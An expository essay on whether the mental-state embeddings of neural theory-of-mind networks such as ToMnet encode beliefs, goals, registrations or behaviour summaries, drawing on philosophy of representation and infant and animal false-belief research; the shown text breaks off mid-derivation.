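# What the mental-state embeddings in neural theory-of-mind models represent: beliefs, goals or something else

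## How a theory-of-mind network works and where its mental-state embedding sits

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others and to recognise that these may differ from one's own. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who walks to a fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again. An onlooker infers that the person is hungry and was looking for something to eat.

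A theory-of-mind network (the *observer*) is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent (the *observed agent*) will do from a record of that agent's past behaviour. To make this prediction, the observer compresses the observed agent's current episode into a *mental-state embedding*, an array of numbers that it passes on to later layers. Nothing in how the network computes these numbers guarantees that they represent what the agent believes or wants, although the name suggests they do.

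Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced that design and called it ToMnet.

### The observer's task

An episode is one run of an agent through one small world, from its starting position until it finishes or runs out of time. ToMnet receives some past episodes of a single agent, the same agent's current episode up to step $t-1$, and the state of the world at step $t$, known as the *query state*. From these it predicts what the agent does from step $t$ onwards. The input includes the whole world and every action the agent takes in these episodes, but not the agent's reward function, internal parameters, identity or policy (the rule by which it chooses actions).

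At test time the network observes an agent that never appeared in training, so Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the task as *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The network trains on many different agents and does best by learning a general method for characterizing a new agent from a few episodes. The researchers call the network's learned weights its general theory of mind, a prior over how agents in this population tend to behave. The embeddings, which the network computes afresh for each agent, are its agent-specific theory of mind. They act as a posterior, which is the prior updated with evidence about that agent.

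This can involve very little psychology, as with the simplest agents in the paper, which move at random according to five fixed action probabilities. The best possible estimate of such an agent's policy depends only on the population it comes from and how often it has taken each action, so the ideal embedding only needs to record those counts. The embeddings ToMnet learned did sort these agents by their action counts.

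A theory-of-mind network can judge a new agent quickly, but only after slow training. In most experiments, ToMnet was trained on two million batches of sixteen samples, or 32 million samples. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for its first six months.

### Beliefs, preferences and goals in a gridworld

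All of ToMnet's experiments take place in gridworlds, mazes of 11 × 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The episode ends when the agent consumes an object by walking onto it, or after 31 steps (51 in the later experiments).

Formally, each maze is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. It is *partially observable* if the agent sees only part of the state. The standard formalism makes reward and visibility properties of the world. Rabinowitz and colleagues move both into the description of the agent, so that agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$ and its own observation function $\omega_i$, which determines what it can see. Two agents in the same maze can then differ in what they are after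 and in how much of the maze is visible to them. An agent with memory also has a hidden state $h_t$, and its policy takes the form

$$\pi_i(\cdot \mid \omega_i(s_t), h_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the true state of the world. The agent acts on what it sees and what it remembers, and never on $s_t$ directly.

This gives the three terms fairly definite meanings. A *preference* is what the agent wants across episodes, such as blue objects over pink ones, and $R_i$ determines it. A *goal* is what the agent is pursuing now, such as reaching one particular object. A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true of the world, and it may be false. Beliefs about things out of view must be stored in $h_t$, which Rabinowitz and colleagues assume does not carry over from one episode to the next.

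Not every agent in the paper has all three. The random agents have no reward function, so it makes little sense to say they have a preference or a goal. A second group sees the entire maze and plans by value iteration, an algorithm that works out the best move from every square. Each of these agents gets nearly all of its reward from one object, and loses 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. They have preferences and goals but are never wrong about where anything is. In one experiment, a fifth of them lost 0.5 per move instead, which was more than they could gain from any object on most journeys, and these agents generally went to the nearest object. An agent's preference and goal can differ in this case, since it may prefer the blue object but head for a pink one that is closer.

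Studying false beliefs requires the third group of agents, neural networks that learned to navigate by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Their mazes contain a fifth object, the subgoal, which does not end the episode. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and 1 for reaching its preferred object, while any other object ends the episode with no reward. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained three "species". Blind agents receive only their own previous action and reward, which they can remember over time. Sighted but stateless agents see a 5 × 5 window around themselves (up to 9 × 9 in later experiments) and have no memory. Sighted and stateful agents have both the window and a memory. A stateful agent can be mistaken about an object it passed ten steps ago, but a stateless agent cannot, because it retains nothing about the object.

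Suppose a stateful agent that prefers blue passes the blue object and walks on to the subgoal. In some of the experiments, when an agent steps on the subgoal there is a 10% chance of a *swap event*, in which the other four objects exchange positions. If this happens outside the agent's window, its memory is out of date. It still prefers blue and its goal is now the blue object, but it has a false belief about where that object is. The observer's input shows the new layout, but the observer has to predict that the agent will walk towards the blue object's old position.

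### From episodes to embeddings

ToMnet has three modules: a character net, a mental-state net and a prediction net. The character net and the mental-state net receive each time step as a stack of 11 × 11 maps. There is one map for the walls, one for each object, one for the agent's position and five for the action, which the network copies onto every square.

The **character net** summarises the agent's past episodes. It processes each one separately with a learned network $f_\theta$ and adds up the results:

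$$e_{\text{char},i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_{ij}).$$

Here $\tau_{ij}$ is the sequence of states and actions that agent $i$ produced in past episode $j$, and $N_{\text{past}}$ is the number of past episodes. The sum, called the *character embedding*, doesn't depend on the order of the episodes. For the planning agents it had 2 or 8 numbers, with no substantial difference in the results. For the reinforcement-learning agents, training went poorly with two numbers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues used eight, computed from four past episodes.

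The **mental-state net** reads the current episode, $k$, as far as it has gone:

$$e_{\text{mental},i} = g_\phi\left([\tau_{ik}]_{0:t-1},\; e_{\text{char},i}\right).$$

The learned network $g_\phi$ works through the episode step by step and updates a grid of memory cells as it goes. Its output is a tensor, a block of numbers, of size 11 × 11 × 32: each square of the maze gets 32 numbers of its own, 3,872 in all. At the very start of an episode, when there is nothing yet to read, the embedding is all zeros. (The formula makes $e_{\text{char}}$ an input to this module. The paper's appendix, which goes through the layers one at a time, lists only states and actions, so it is unclear where the character embedding enters.)

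The **prediction net** takes both embeddings and the query state $x_t$. It copies the eight character numbers onto every square, stacks them with $e_{\text{mental}}$ and the map of the current maze, and passes the stack through a shared set of layers that branch into separate outputs. One of these is the predicted policy,

$$\hat\pi(\cdot \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}),$$

a probability for each of the five possible next actions.

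The wiring gives some indication of what $e_{\text{mental}}$ is for. The query state is a snapshot with no history, so the prediction net can get information about earlier events in the current episode only through $e_{\text{mental}}$. Events that bear on the next move might include which corridors the agent has explored or whether the blue object ever came into its window. $e_{\text{mental}}$ does not need to hold the objects' present positions, because the prediction net gets those directly.

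The two embeddings differ only in which episodes they come from, so neither is limited to "preferences" or "beliefs". For example, a long detour to a blue object in the current episode is evidence of a preference, and the mental-state net can record it. The mental-state embedding is also large enough that the net doesn't have to be selective. A full episode of 51 steps, with a row, a column and an action for each step, takes 153 numbers, and the embedding has room for many times that.

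The ToMnet experiments on random agents and on planning agents used no mental-state net, because the observer's query was always the first state of a new episode. All the ToMnet evidence on mental-state embeddings therefore comes from the experiments on reinforcement-learning agents.

### What training rewards

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three modules together to minimize three equally weighted losses. Each loss is small when the observer assigned a high probability to what the agent went on to do.

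The first concerns the agent's next action $a_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}).$$

The second concerns which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode, where $c_k$ records whether it consumes object $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consumption}} = \sum_k -\log p_{c_k}(c_k \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}).$$

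The third concerns where the agent will spend its time. The *successor representation* is a map of the maze that shows how much the agent will occupy each square $s$ from now on, with later visits counting for less:

$$M_\gamma(s) \propto \sum_{n=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{n}\,[\,s_{t+n}=s\,], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{future}} = -\sum_\gamma \sum_s M_\gamma(s)\,\log \hat{M}_\gamma(s).$$

The square bracket is 1 if the agent is on square $s$ after $n$ more steps and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The sign $\propto$ means that the map $M_\gamma$ is scaled to sum to one, and $\hat{M}_\gamma$ is the observer's prediction of that map. ToMnet predicts three such maps, for $\gamma$ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. A visit ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.001 in the first, 0.35 in the second and 0.90 in the third, so the first map covers the next few moves and the third covers more or less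 the rest of the episode.

None of these losses has a target for $e_{\text{mental}}$ itself. Training backpropagates the error from the outputs, through the prediction net, into the embedding and the module that produces it, making adjustments that reduce the error. The name "mental state" therefore describes what Rabinowitz and colleagues intended the module to represent. Training would favour a record of the agent's belief about the blue object and a list of recently visited squares equally if both lowered the loss by the same amount.

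Even if the embedding contained beliefs, the training loss would not favor encoding them in a readable form. For any reversible scrambling $S$ of the embedding's 3,872 numbers, a mental-state net that outputs $S(e_{\text{mental}})$ and a prediction net that first undoes $S$ would together make the same predictions as the original pair and have the same loss.

In some experiments Rabinowitz and colleagues did add a term that acts on the embeddings directly, an information bottleneck. Both embeddings become probability distributions $q$, and the observer pays for every departure from a fixed, uninformative distribution $p$:

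$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bottleneck}} = \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(e_{\text{char}})\,\|\,p(e_{\text{char}})\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(e_{\text{mental}})\,\|\,p(e_{\text{mental}})\big),$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.01 during training. This puts a price on the amount of information in the embedding, at the same rate whether the information concerns a belief, a goal or a habit of turning left. (One later version of ToMnet also learned to output the agents' beliefs, from labels. Those labels too attach to an output and not to the embedding.)

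Later papers describe the situation similarly. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, classifies ToMnet's method as implicit reasoning. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) call ToMnet's learned representations opaque, "with no guaranteed correspondence to specific mental state components". They add that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and that without labels nobody can tell a model that infers mental states from one that has learned something correlated with them. They propose a network with separate, labelled channels for belief and desire, but labels are hard to get outside a simulator. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that true mental-state information is unavailable in all realistic settings, and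 that an observer should learn from the difference between predicted and observed behaviour, which is how the basic ToMnet learns.

How much it matters what the embedding encodes depends on what the network is for. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted the network to predict well. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a person's understanding of others should be judged by how far it helps with prediction and planning, and that it need not match the machinery inside the other's head. By that standard, an embedding that leads to accurate predictions is sufficient, whatever it encodes. But they also hoped to make artificial agents easier for people to interpret, by building intermediary systems that turn behaviour into "more digestible forms". Someone who uses the observer to find out what an agent believes needs the embedding, or something computed from it, to represent beliefs,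 and low prediction error doesn't prove that it does.

### Later networks with the same two embeddings

*Theory of Machine Networks* (2018), published the same year, simplified the theory-of-mind network's architecture and applied it to complex deterministic machines, as a stand-in for conscious and less predictable subjects. Few people would say such machines have beliefs, so this use illustrates how few assumptions about the observed system are built into the architecture.

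*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) draws on psychology's distinction between stable character traits and transient mental states. Its network, Trait-ToM, keeps both embeddings but combines them differently. Where ToMnet gives the character embedding to the prediction net as another input, Trait-ToM uses it to generate the weights of that net's final layers, so an agent's character determines how the observer turns a given mental-state embedding into a prediction. Trait-ToM also trains on labels for the agent's preferred colour and its current intention (to find an object, go to it or pick it up). These labels attach to an output vector downstream of $e_{\text{mental}}$, so they make the embedding more likely to carry information about intentions, but no part of it is reserved for them.

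The same group's next network, ToMMY, blurs the line between the two embeddings. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, objected that squeezing an agent's entire history into one short vector loses rare and distant events. ToMMY therefore stores the past episodes in a memory. It picks out the ten moments of the current episode that most resemble the present state, uses each as a query $q_m$ to retrieve related material $\bar v_m$ from the past, and averages:

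$$e_{\text{mental}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathrm{concat}(\bar v_m, q_m),$$

with $M = 10$ and learned weights $\alpha_m$ for the importance of each moment. The symbol is the same as ToMnet's, but this embedding contains pieces of earlier episodes by construction. A finding about one network's $e_{\text{mental}}$ need not hold for another's.

In ToMCAT (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025), the observer is also a player. It works with a teammate in a simulated kitchen, sees only part of what happens, and uses its embeddings to plan. ToMCAT averages over past episodes, whereas ToMnet adds them up. Its mental-state embedding covers the last ten steps and has 8 numbers, compared with 3,872 in ToMnet's. The network also takes in a description of the observer's own reward weights, so the "mental state" depends partly on the observer. The outputs include the teammate's next action,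 statistics of its future behaviour, and the sign of each of its reward weights, which amounts to a labelled preference.

ToMCAT offers some evidence that both embeddings contain useful information. When the planner had only the recent history to guide it, its teams averaged a task reward of 9.4. Adding the mental-state embedding alone raised this to 12.1, the character embedding alone to 18.9, and both together to 22.8. A planner could benefit this way from a teammate's inferred goal or from a good summary of where the teammate has just been walking, so these results don't show what the mental-state embedding represents.

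Language-model agents now have a similar kind of embedding. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce ten continuous vectors about its partner before it reasons and acts. The only loss is the mismatch (in cosine similarity) between these vectors and hidden states taken from the partner's written-out reasoning. ToMnet's losses, by contrast, compare predictions with behaviour and give the embedding no target of its own. Training this way requires access to the partner's hidden states, and the partner must run on the same underlying model so that the two sets of vectors are comparable. The hidden states are unlabelled, so vectors that matched them perfectly would hold the same information, but researchers would still have to work out what it represents.

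## What the embedding could represent

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation", and in that sense the mental-state embedding counts as one by definition. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for a state that stands in for a particular thing and thereby helps explain what the system does. In this narrower sense, the embedding might represent beliefs, goals, or something with no mental content.

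### What it takes to represent something

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for representation, which she offers as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. She wrote them for language models, but they fit any system in which an upstream part turns an input into a vector and a downstream part turns that vector into an output. In ToMnet, the upstream part is the mental-state net, the downstream part is the prediction net, and the vector is $e_{\text{mental}}$.

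The vector must carry *information* about the property in question. Let $Z$ be the property (say, the square where the agent takes the blue object to be) and $h$ the vector. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before anyone looks at the vector and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This is an easy condition to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing factory as well as about the streets. Or suppose that agents are right about where the blue object is in 95 episodes out of 100. An embedding that held only the object's real position would then give the believed position correctly 95% of the time.

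The network must also *use* the information for its task. According to Harding, this means the output would get worse if someone reduced the information about $Z$ in the vector and changed nothing else. Changing nothing else is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties, so removing information about the agent's belief may also remove some information about the agent's goal.

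Finally, the vector must be able to *misrepresent* $Z$. Suppose the agent glimpses the blue object at the edge of its window, but the mental-state net produces the embedding it would produce for an agent that had seen nothing. The prediction net will then predict a search, but the agent will walk straight to the object. This criterion conflicts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes as factive: a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, no representation could be wrong. Mutual information is defined over a whole set of cases, so it allows for errors in individual ones.

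Yetman objects that the misrepresentation criterion is too strong. Harding includes it because correct representations should explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. But a driver who keeps to the highways does just as well with a map of Toronto that is wrong about everything except the highways, and someone who always lines up a perfect map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. Success depends on how the map is used as well as on its accuracy, so Yetman drops the criterion and instead requires that the information enable *robust* behaviour, which holds up when conditions change a little, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour.

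I think this damages Harding's reason for the criterion more than the criterion itself.

The faulty map is wrong about most streets, so it clearly can misrepresent. Harding also allows that an error will usually, though not always, worsen performance. The criterion is useful in practice too, because anyone who holds that the embedding represents beliefs must say what would count as an error.

Yetman also criticizes Harding for tying representation to one task at a time. A map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. Likewise, a representation of where the agent thinks the blue object is should affect ToMnet's predictions of the agent's next move, which object it will consume and where it will spend its time. If an activation affected only one of these predictions, it would look more like a shortcut for that output.

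In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose further requirements for representations of a language model's own beliefs. They suggest that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subject matters and used by the model, each to some degree. Most of these requirements also apply to beliefs that a network attributes to someone else. Coherence would mean that the embedding doesn't represent the agent as fully convinced that the blue object is on two squares at once. Uniformity would mean that one decoding method works for both the blue and pink objects, in mazes of every layout. The accuracy requirement has to change, because the embedding should match what the agent believes, whether or not it is true.

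Herrmann and Levinstein also show that something that merely correlates with truth can easily be mistaken for a belief. Other researchers had trained probes (small models that predict a quantity from a network's activations) to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were detecting something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

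### One episode, seven candidates

An embedding that marks the blue object as "left" could represent either that the object is on the left or that the agent thinks it is. If the object has moved to the right, the first is false, but the second may still be true. One can be true while the other is false only if the agent is wrong about the object's location or doesn't know it.

Goals need a similar distinction, between the agent's desire and the observer's representation of it. Yetman's account covers only representations that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, and not those that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires. It still covers the observer's representation of a goal, because when the agent wants the blue object, the observer only keeps track of what the agent wants and can be wrong about it.

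A hypothetical agent in ToMnet's maze prefers the blue object and can see two squares in every direction. On its way to the subgoal, it passes the blue object on the left and the pink object at the top, but it never sees the green object on the right. As the agent steps on the subgoal, a swap event exchanges the blue and green objects, while the other two happen to stay where they are. Both swapped objects are four squares away, so the agent doesn't see the swap. It then takes one step to the left.

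That last step matters for the example. The mental-state net reads the episode only up to step $t-1$, and the query state supplies step $t$. At the instant of the swap, the net has only the old layout to work from, and even a plain record of the world would have the blue object on the left. One step later, the net has read the new layout too. The embedding could then hold any of the following:

| Candidate | Blue object: agent saw it on the left, now on the right | Green object: agent never saw it, now on the left | Pink object: agent saw it at the top, doesn't want it |
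|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Very probably on the left | Somewhere the agent hasn't looked | Very probably at the top |
| Current goal | "Reach the blue object" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plan stage | "Subgoal done, final object next" | The same | The same |
| Record of world states | Left until the swap, right since | Right until the swap, left since | At the top throughout |
| Registration | Left | Nothing | Top |
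| Summary of behaviour | Agent came close to the left-hand place, went on to the subgoal, stepped left | Agent never came close | Agent came close to the top |
| Observer's distribution | Mostly "wants blue, thinks it is on the left" | Mostly "has no idea where it is" | Mostly "thinks it is at the top" |

The correct prediction is that the agent will keep going left. If the embedding held only the goal, the prediction net would locate the blue object in the query state and predict a walk to the right. It would make the same mistake if the embedding held only the plan stage and the preference came from the character embedding. Any of the other five candidates can support the correct prediction. So an observer that passes a false-belief test, like the one Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet, must have more information than a goal or a plan stage, but passing doesn't show which of the five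 it has.

An embedding can also represent more than one of these candidates at once. It has 32 numbers for every square, which is enough for a map of the agent's beliefs, a goal and much other information.

### Belief, goal and plan stage

Rabinowitz and colleagues labelled the agents' beliefs about each object with 122 probabilities, one for each square and one for the object being absent, so these beliefs come in degrees. Swaps happen on one in ten visits to the subgoal, so a well-calibrated agent that had seen no sign of a swap would assign the left a probability of at least 90% but less than 100%.

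The goal is harder to define because it has two natural descriptions. It could be "reach the blue object", which doesn't specify a location, or "reach that square on the left", which already depends on where the agent believes the blue object is. If a researcher found that the embedding encoded the left-hand square, they couldn't tell from this case alone whether it represented where the agent thinks the blue object is or where the agent is going.

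In the same episode, the agent already has a belief about the blue object before it reaches the subgoal, but it is heading somewhere else. If the left-hand square is marked at that point, the mark doesn't represent the agent's current destination, though it could represent a later step in the agent's plan. The pink object makes for a stricter test, because the agent has a belief about it but never intends to go there. However, walking onto the pink object would end the episode without a reward, so the agent has to steer around it, and the object's believed position matters whenever it is near the route. The informative case is therefore an unwanted object far from the route. If the embedding changes with the agent's belief about that object, it represents more than a goal and a route.

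The plan stage is easy to confuse with the goal, since both change when an agent reaches the subgoal. The difference is clearer when comparing agents. Past the subgoal, an agent that prefers blue and one that prefers pink are at the same stage with different goals. An agent still searching for the blue object has the same goal as one walking towards it, but is at an earlier stage. Trait-ToM's intention labels (find an object, go to it, pick it up) are closer to stages than to goals. In ToMnet's task, the embedding may not need to store the stage, because the query state already shows it if the subgoal disappears from the map once the agent has consumed it.

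### Records and registrations

A record of past world states includes things the agent never saw, so the green object can distinguish such a record from a belief. The record contains the object's exact position before and after the swap, while the agent knows at most that the object must be somewhere the agent hasn't looked.

Another way to separate them is to change what the agent can see and keep everything else fixed. Some of ToMnet's observed agents had a 3 × 3 window, which reaches one square in each direction, and others had a 9 × 9 window, which reaches four. Suppose one agent of each kind takes the same path past a blue object three squares away. Their records are identical, but only the agent with the larger window has a belief about where the object is.

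This case also limits what ToMnet's embedding can represent. The observer has to infer an agent's field of view from its behaviour, so if two agents with different fields of view have behaved identically in the current episode, only the character embedding can distinguish them. If the mental-state net doesn't receive that embedding (the paper is unclear on this), $e_{\text{mental}}$ must be the same for both agents, and it can't accurately represent what each believes when their beliefs differ. The prediction net would have to compute each agent's belief by combining $e_{\text{mental}}$, which would be something like a record of the episode, with the field of view in $e_{\text{char}}$.

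Such a record would still meet the information criterion for belief, because the layouts, the path and the window are enough to calculate what the agent saw. A decoder powerful enough to do this calculation would recover the belief from the embedding even if the model had never computed it.

A *registration* is much closer to a belief. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where children under about four fail the standard false-belief tests but infants seem to pass simpler ones. Onishi and Baillargeon had 15-month-olds watch an actor see a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while the actor's view was blocked. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than when she reached into the green one, which suggests they expected her to reach into the green one.

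Apperly and Butterfill, in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, explain the discrepancy by positing an efficient but inflexible system alongside a flexible one that is demanding and slow to develop. The efficient system represents states that guide action as beliefs do but have no propositional (sentence-like) content. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what someone could represent that would let her track other people's false beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs. Their answer is a registration, which relates an agent to an object and the place where the agent last encountered it.

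In the main example the registration of the blue object is "left", the same as the belief. To separate the two, Apperly and Butterfill suggest looking at what beliefs can contain and how they interact. No study they knew of had shown infants tracking beliefs with contents like "there is no red ball in the cupboard", and infants may treat each belief as independent of the others. Both limits have counterparts in the maze:

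- **An object the agent never saw.** If the agent has explored everything except the right-hand side, it can conclude that the green object must be there. It has a belief about the green object but no registration of it.
- **A swap that the agent partly sees.** Suppose that, as the agent steps on the subgoal, the orange object beside it suddenly turns into the pink one. An agent that has learned how swap events work now has reason to doubt that the blue object is still on the left. Its registration of the blue object stays exactly as it was.

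Mistakes about identity also distinguish beliefs from registrations. *Do we use different tools to mindread a defendant and a goalkeeper?* describes a task by Low and Watts with a puppet that is blue on one side and red on the other, which the participant knows and the agent does not. The puppet moves into the right-hand box and then into the left-hand one, and the participant has to predict where an agent who prefers blue will look. If the agent saw the blue side on the first move and the red side on the second, it will think there are two puppets and look for the blue one on the right. A participant who tracks only the agent's registration will predict a search on the left, where the single puppet ended up. ToMnet's mazes can't test this, because every object has one fixed colour.

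Apperly and Butterfill call such errors *signature limits*, a term they take from research on number cognition. After 14-month-old infants see three objects go into a box, they often search it three times, but after seeing four go in, they tend to search only once. A strange, specific failure like this shows which system produces the successes. An observer network that relied on registrations should likewise keep predicting a confident walk to the left after the agent has seen part of a swap.

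That test works only if the observed agents themselves make the inference. They are small networks with simple memories, and they may retain only where they last saw each object. In that case, registrations would predict their behavior as well as beliefs would, and training would not push ToMnet to compute anything richer.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

A summary of behaviour has no mental content. In the example, it records that the agent came close to the blue object, went on to the subgoal and has now stepped left. The prediction net adds a regularity learned in training, that agents go back to where they were last close to the object they usually consume. Perner and Ruffman, whom Apperly and Butterfill cite, similarly explain the infants' looking times by the rule that "people look for objects where they last set eyes on them".

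*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) reviews three other theories that researchers have used to explain how an observer could pass false-belief tasks without attributing beliefs to anyone. In the association theory, the observer has learned which effects follow which actions. In the simulation theory, the observer matches the action to its own motor system. In the teleological theory, the observer assumes an outcome is the goal if the action reaches it efficiently. Association is the obvious option for ToMnet, because it has no actions of its own to match and was trained on millions of examples of how episodes continue.

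Researchers on animal cognition have disagreed about similar cases for decades. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) describes a well-known series of experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee sat in cages facing each other with two walls between them. The dominant almost always got the food when the same piece was available to both, but the subordinate obtained more food when one piece was visible only to the subordinate. Apperly and Butterfill summarize comparable behavior in scrub-jays, which prefer to hide food behind an obstacle when a competitor is present and, when they later recover food in private, prefer to start with what a competitor watched them hide.

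On a mind-reading interpretation, the subordinate chimpanzee works out what the dominant can see. Povinelli and Vonk defend the alternative that chimpanzees track gaze in purely behavioural terms. The subordinate may have learned only that dominants go for food they have been facing. Any mind-reader has to infer mental states from observable cues, so an animal that connected the same cues directly to behaviour would make the same predictions. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the logical problem.

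Appeals to simplicity haven't settled the question. Apperly and Butterfill point out that in the parallel debate about infants, both sides claim that their theory is simpler. A better argument for mind-reading is that one intermediate state can replace many separate rules. Yetman makes this case for representations in general, using an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers every case, whereas an account in terms of basic physical or neural processes needs a different explanation for each. But this argument only supports there being some intermediate state, which could be a registration just as well as a belief.

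Other replies propose experiments that separate the mental state from the cues. Povinelli and Vonk themselves have proposed giving an animal first-hand experience of two visors, one opaque and one see-through, and then testing whether it expects different behaviour from others who wear them. It would have no earlier observations of visor-wearers to rely on. Lurz suggests cases in which the object in another animal's line of sight looks different from how it really is. ToMnet couldn't take the visor test, because it only observes other agents and has no first-hand experience of the maze. The model of Bianco and colleagues comes closer, because it learns to attribute beliefs by observing its own decision processes.

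*Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?" (2013)* calls the choice between simple generalisation about behaviour and a full theory of mind "surely a false alternative". It cites several theorists who credit animals and infants with abilities between the two. Registrations are one such intermediate possibility.

Aru and Vicente report that an artificial agent can learn the chimpanzees' task by reinforcement learning. With food as its only incentive, the agent learned to approach food that the dominant agent wasn't observing and mostly avoid food that the dominant was observing. They conclude that it behaves *as if* it took the dominant's view into account. This caution is right because the reward would have been the same however the network solved the problem.

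Researchers can examine a network's activations as well as its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point about language models, which offer little behavioural evidence of belief but complete internal access. For the mental-state embedding, researchers could compare agents' routes. Two agents may reach the subgoal by very different paths that both bring the blue object into view. Two others may take nearly identical paths, but one passes two squares from the object and the other three, so only one of them sees it. A summary of behaviour should differ a lot between the first two agents and hardly at all between the second two. A registration of the blue object should be the same for the first two and different for the second two. If some part of the embedding matched the pattern expected of a registration across many mazes, calling it a summary of behaviour would no longer explain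 much.

### What learning to predict favours

The remaining candidate is a probability distribution over what the agent might think and want, since the observer usually can't be sure of either. This distribution has to cover combinations of mental states. Suppose the observer has no past episodes and sees only that the agent stepped left after the swap. The agent may want blue, have a small window and think the blue object is still on the left. Or it may want green, have a large window and have seen the green object arrive there. An agent that wanted blue and saw the swap would have gone right. If the embedding stored the probabilities of each preference and each window size separately, it would lose the link between wanting blue and having a small window.

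The observer's uncertainty also differs from the agent's. An agent that is undecided between left and right might check the nearer side first. If the agent is certain of one side but the observer doesn't know which, the agent will walk confidently in that direction, and the observer can tell which side it is after a step or two.

There is a general reason to expect something like this distribution in a network that has learned to predict well. A *sufficient statistic* of the past is a summary that predicts the future as well as the entire past does. Write $\tau$ for the current episode up to step $t-1$. For the agent's next action $a_t$, the embedding is sufficient if

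$$p(a_t \mid \tau, x_t, e_{\text{char}}) = p(a_t \mid e_{\text{mental}}, x_t, e_{\text{char}}).$$

If $e_{\text{mental}}$ depends only on $\tau$ and $e_{\text{char}}$, ToMnet's average action loss splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{H(a_t \mid \tau, x_t, e_{\text{char}})}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{I(a_t; \tau \mid e_{\text{mental}}, x_t, e_{\text{char}})}_{\text{lost in the embedding}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{prediction net's error}}.$$

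The unavoidable part is the randomness that would remain even given the whole episode. The middle part is the predictive information lost in the mental-state net, which is never negative and is zero exactly when the embedding is sufficient. The last part measures how far the predicted policy $\hat\pi$ is from the best prediction that the embedding allows. Training reduces the total, so it tends to push the embedding towards sufficiency. The same reasoning applies to the other outputs, and to every point in an episode, because Rabinowitz and colleagues cut each training episode at a random step. Before the subgoal, for example, the embedding should already encode where the agent saw the blue object, since that helps to predict what it will consume later. How close a real network gets to sufficiency depends on its size, its data and how well it is optimised.

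The random agents are the one case where the ideal statistic is easy to write down. The researchers drew each agent's action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameter $\alpha$ determines how evenly an agent tends to spread its actions. After $N$ observed actions, $n_a$ of them action $a$, the best estimate for that action is

$$\frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

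Seeing an agent move left once raises the estimated probability of "left" from 0.2 to 0.96 if $\alpha = 0.01$, but only to 0.25 if $\alpha = 3$. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the network as capturing "the sufficient statistics" of an agent's behaviour. That result concerns only the character embedding, and the statistics here are the five action counts, which summarise only behaviour.

For agents with memories and goals, a distribution over mental states is sufficient too. Let $z$ stand for a complete combination of preference, field of view, memory and goal. The agent acts only on $z$ and what it sees, so

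$$p(a_t \mid \tau, x_t, e_{\text{char}}) = \sum_z p(a_t \mid z, x_t)\; p(z \mid \tau, e_{\text{char}}).$$

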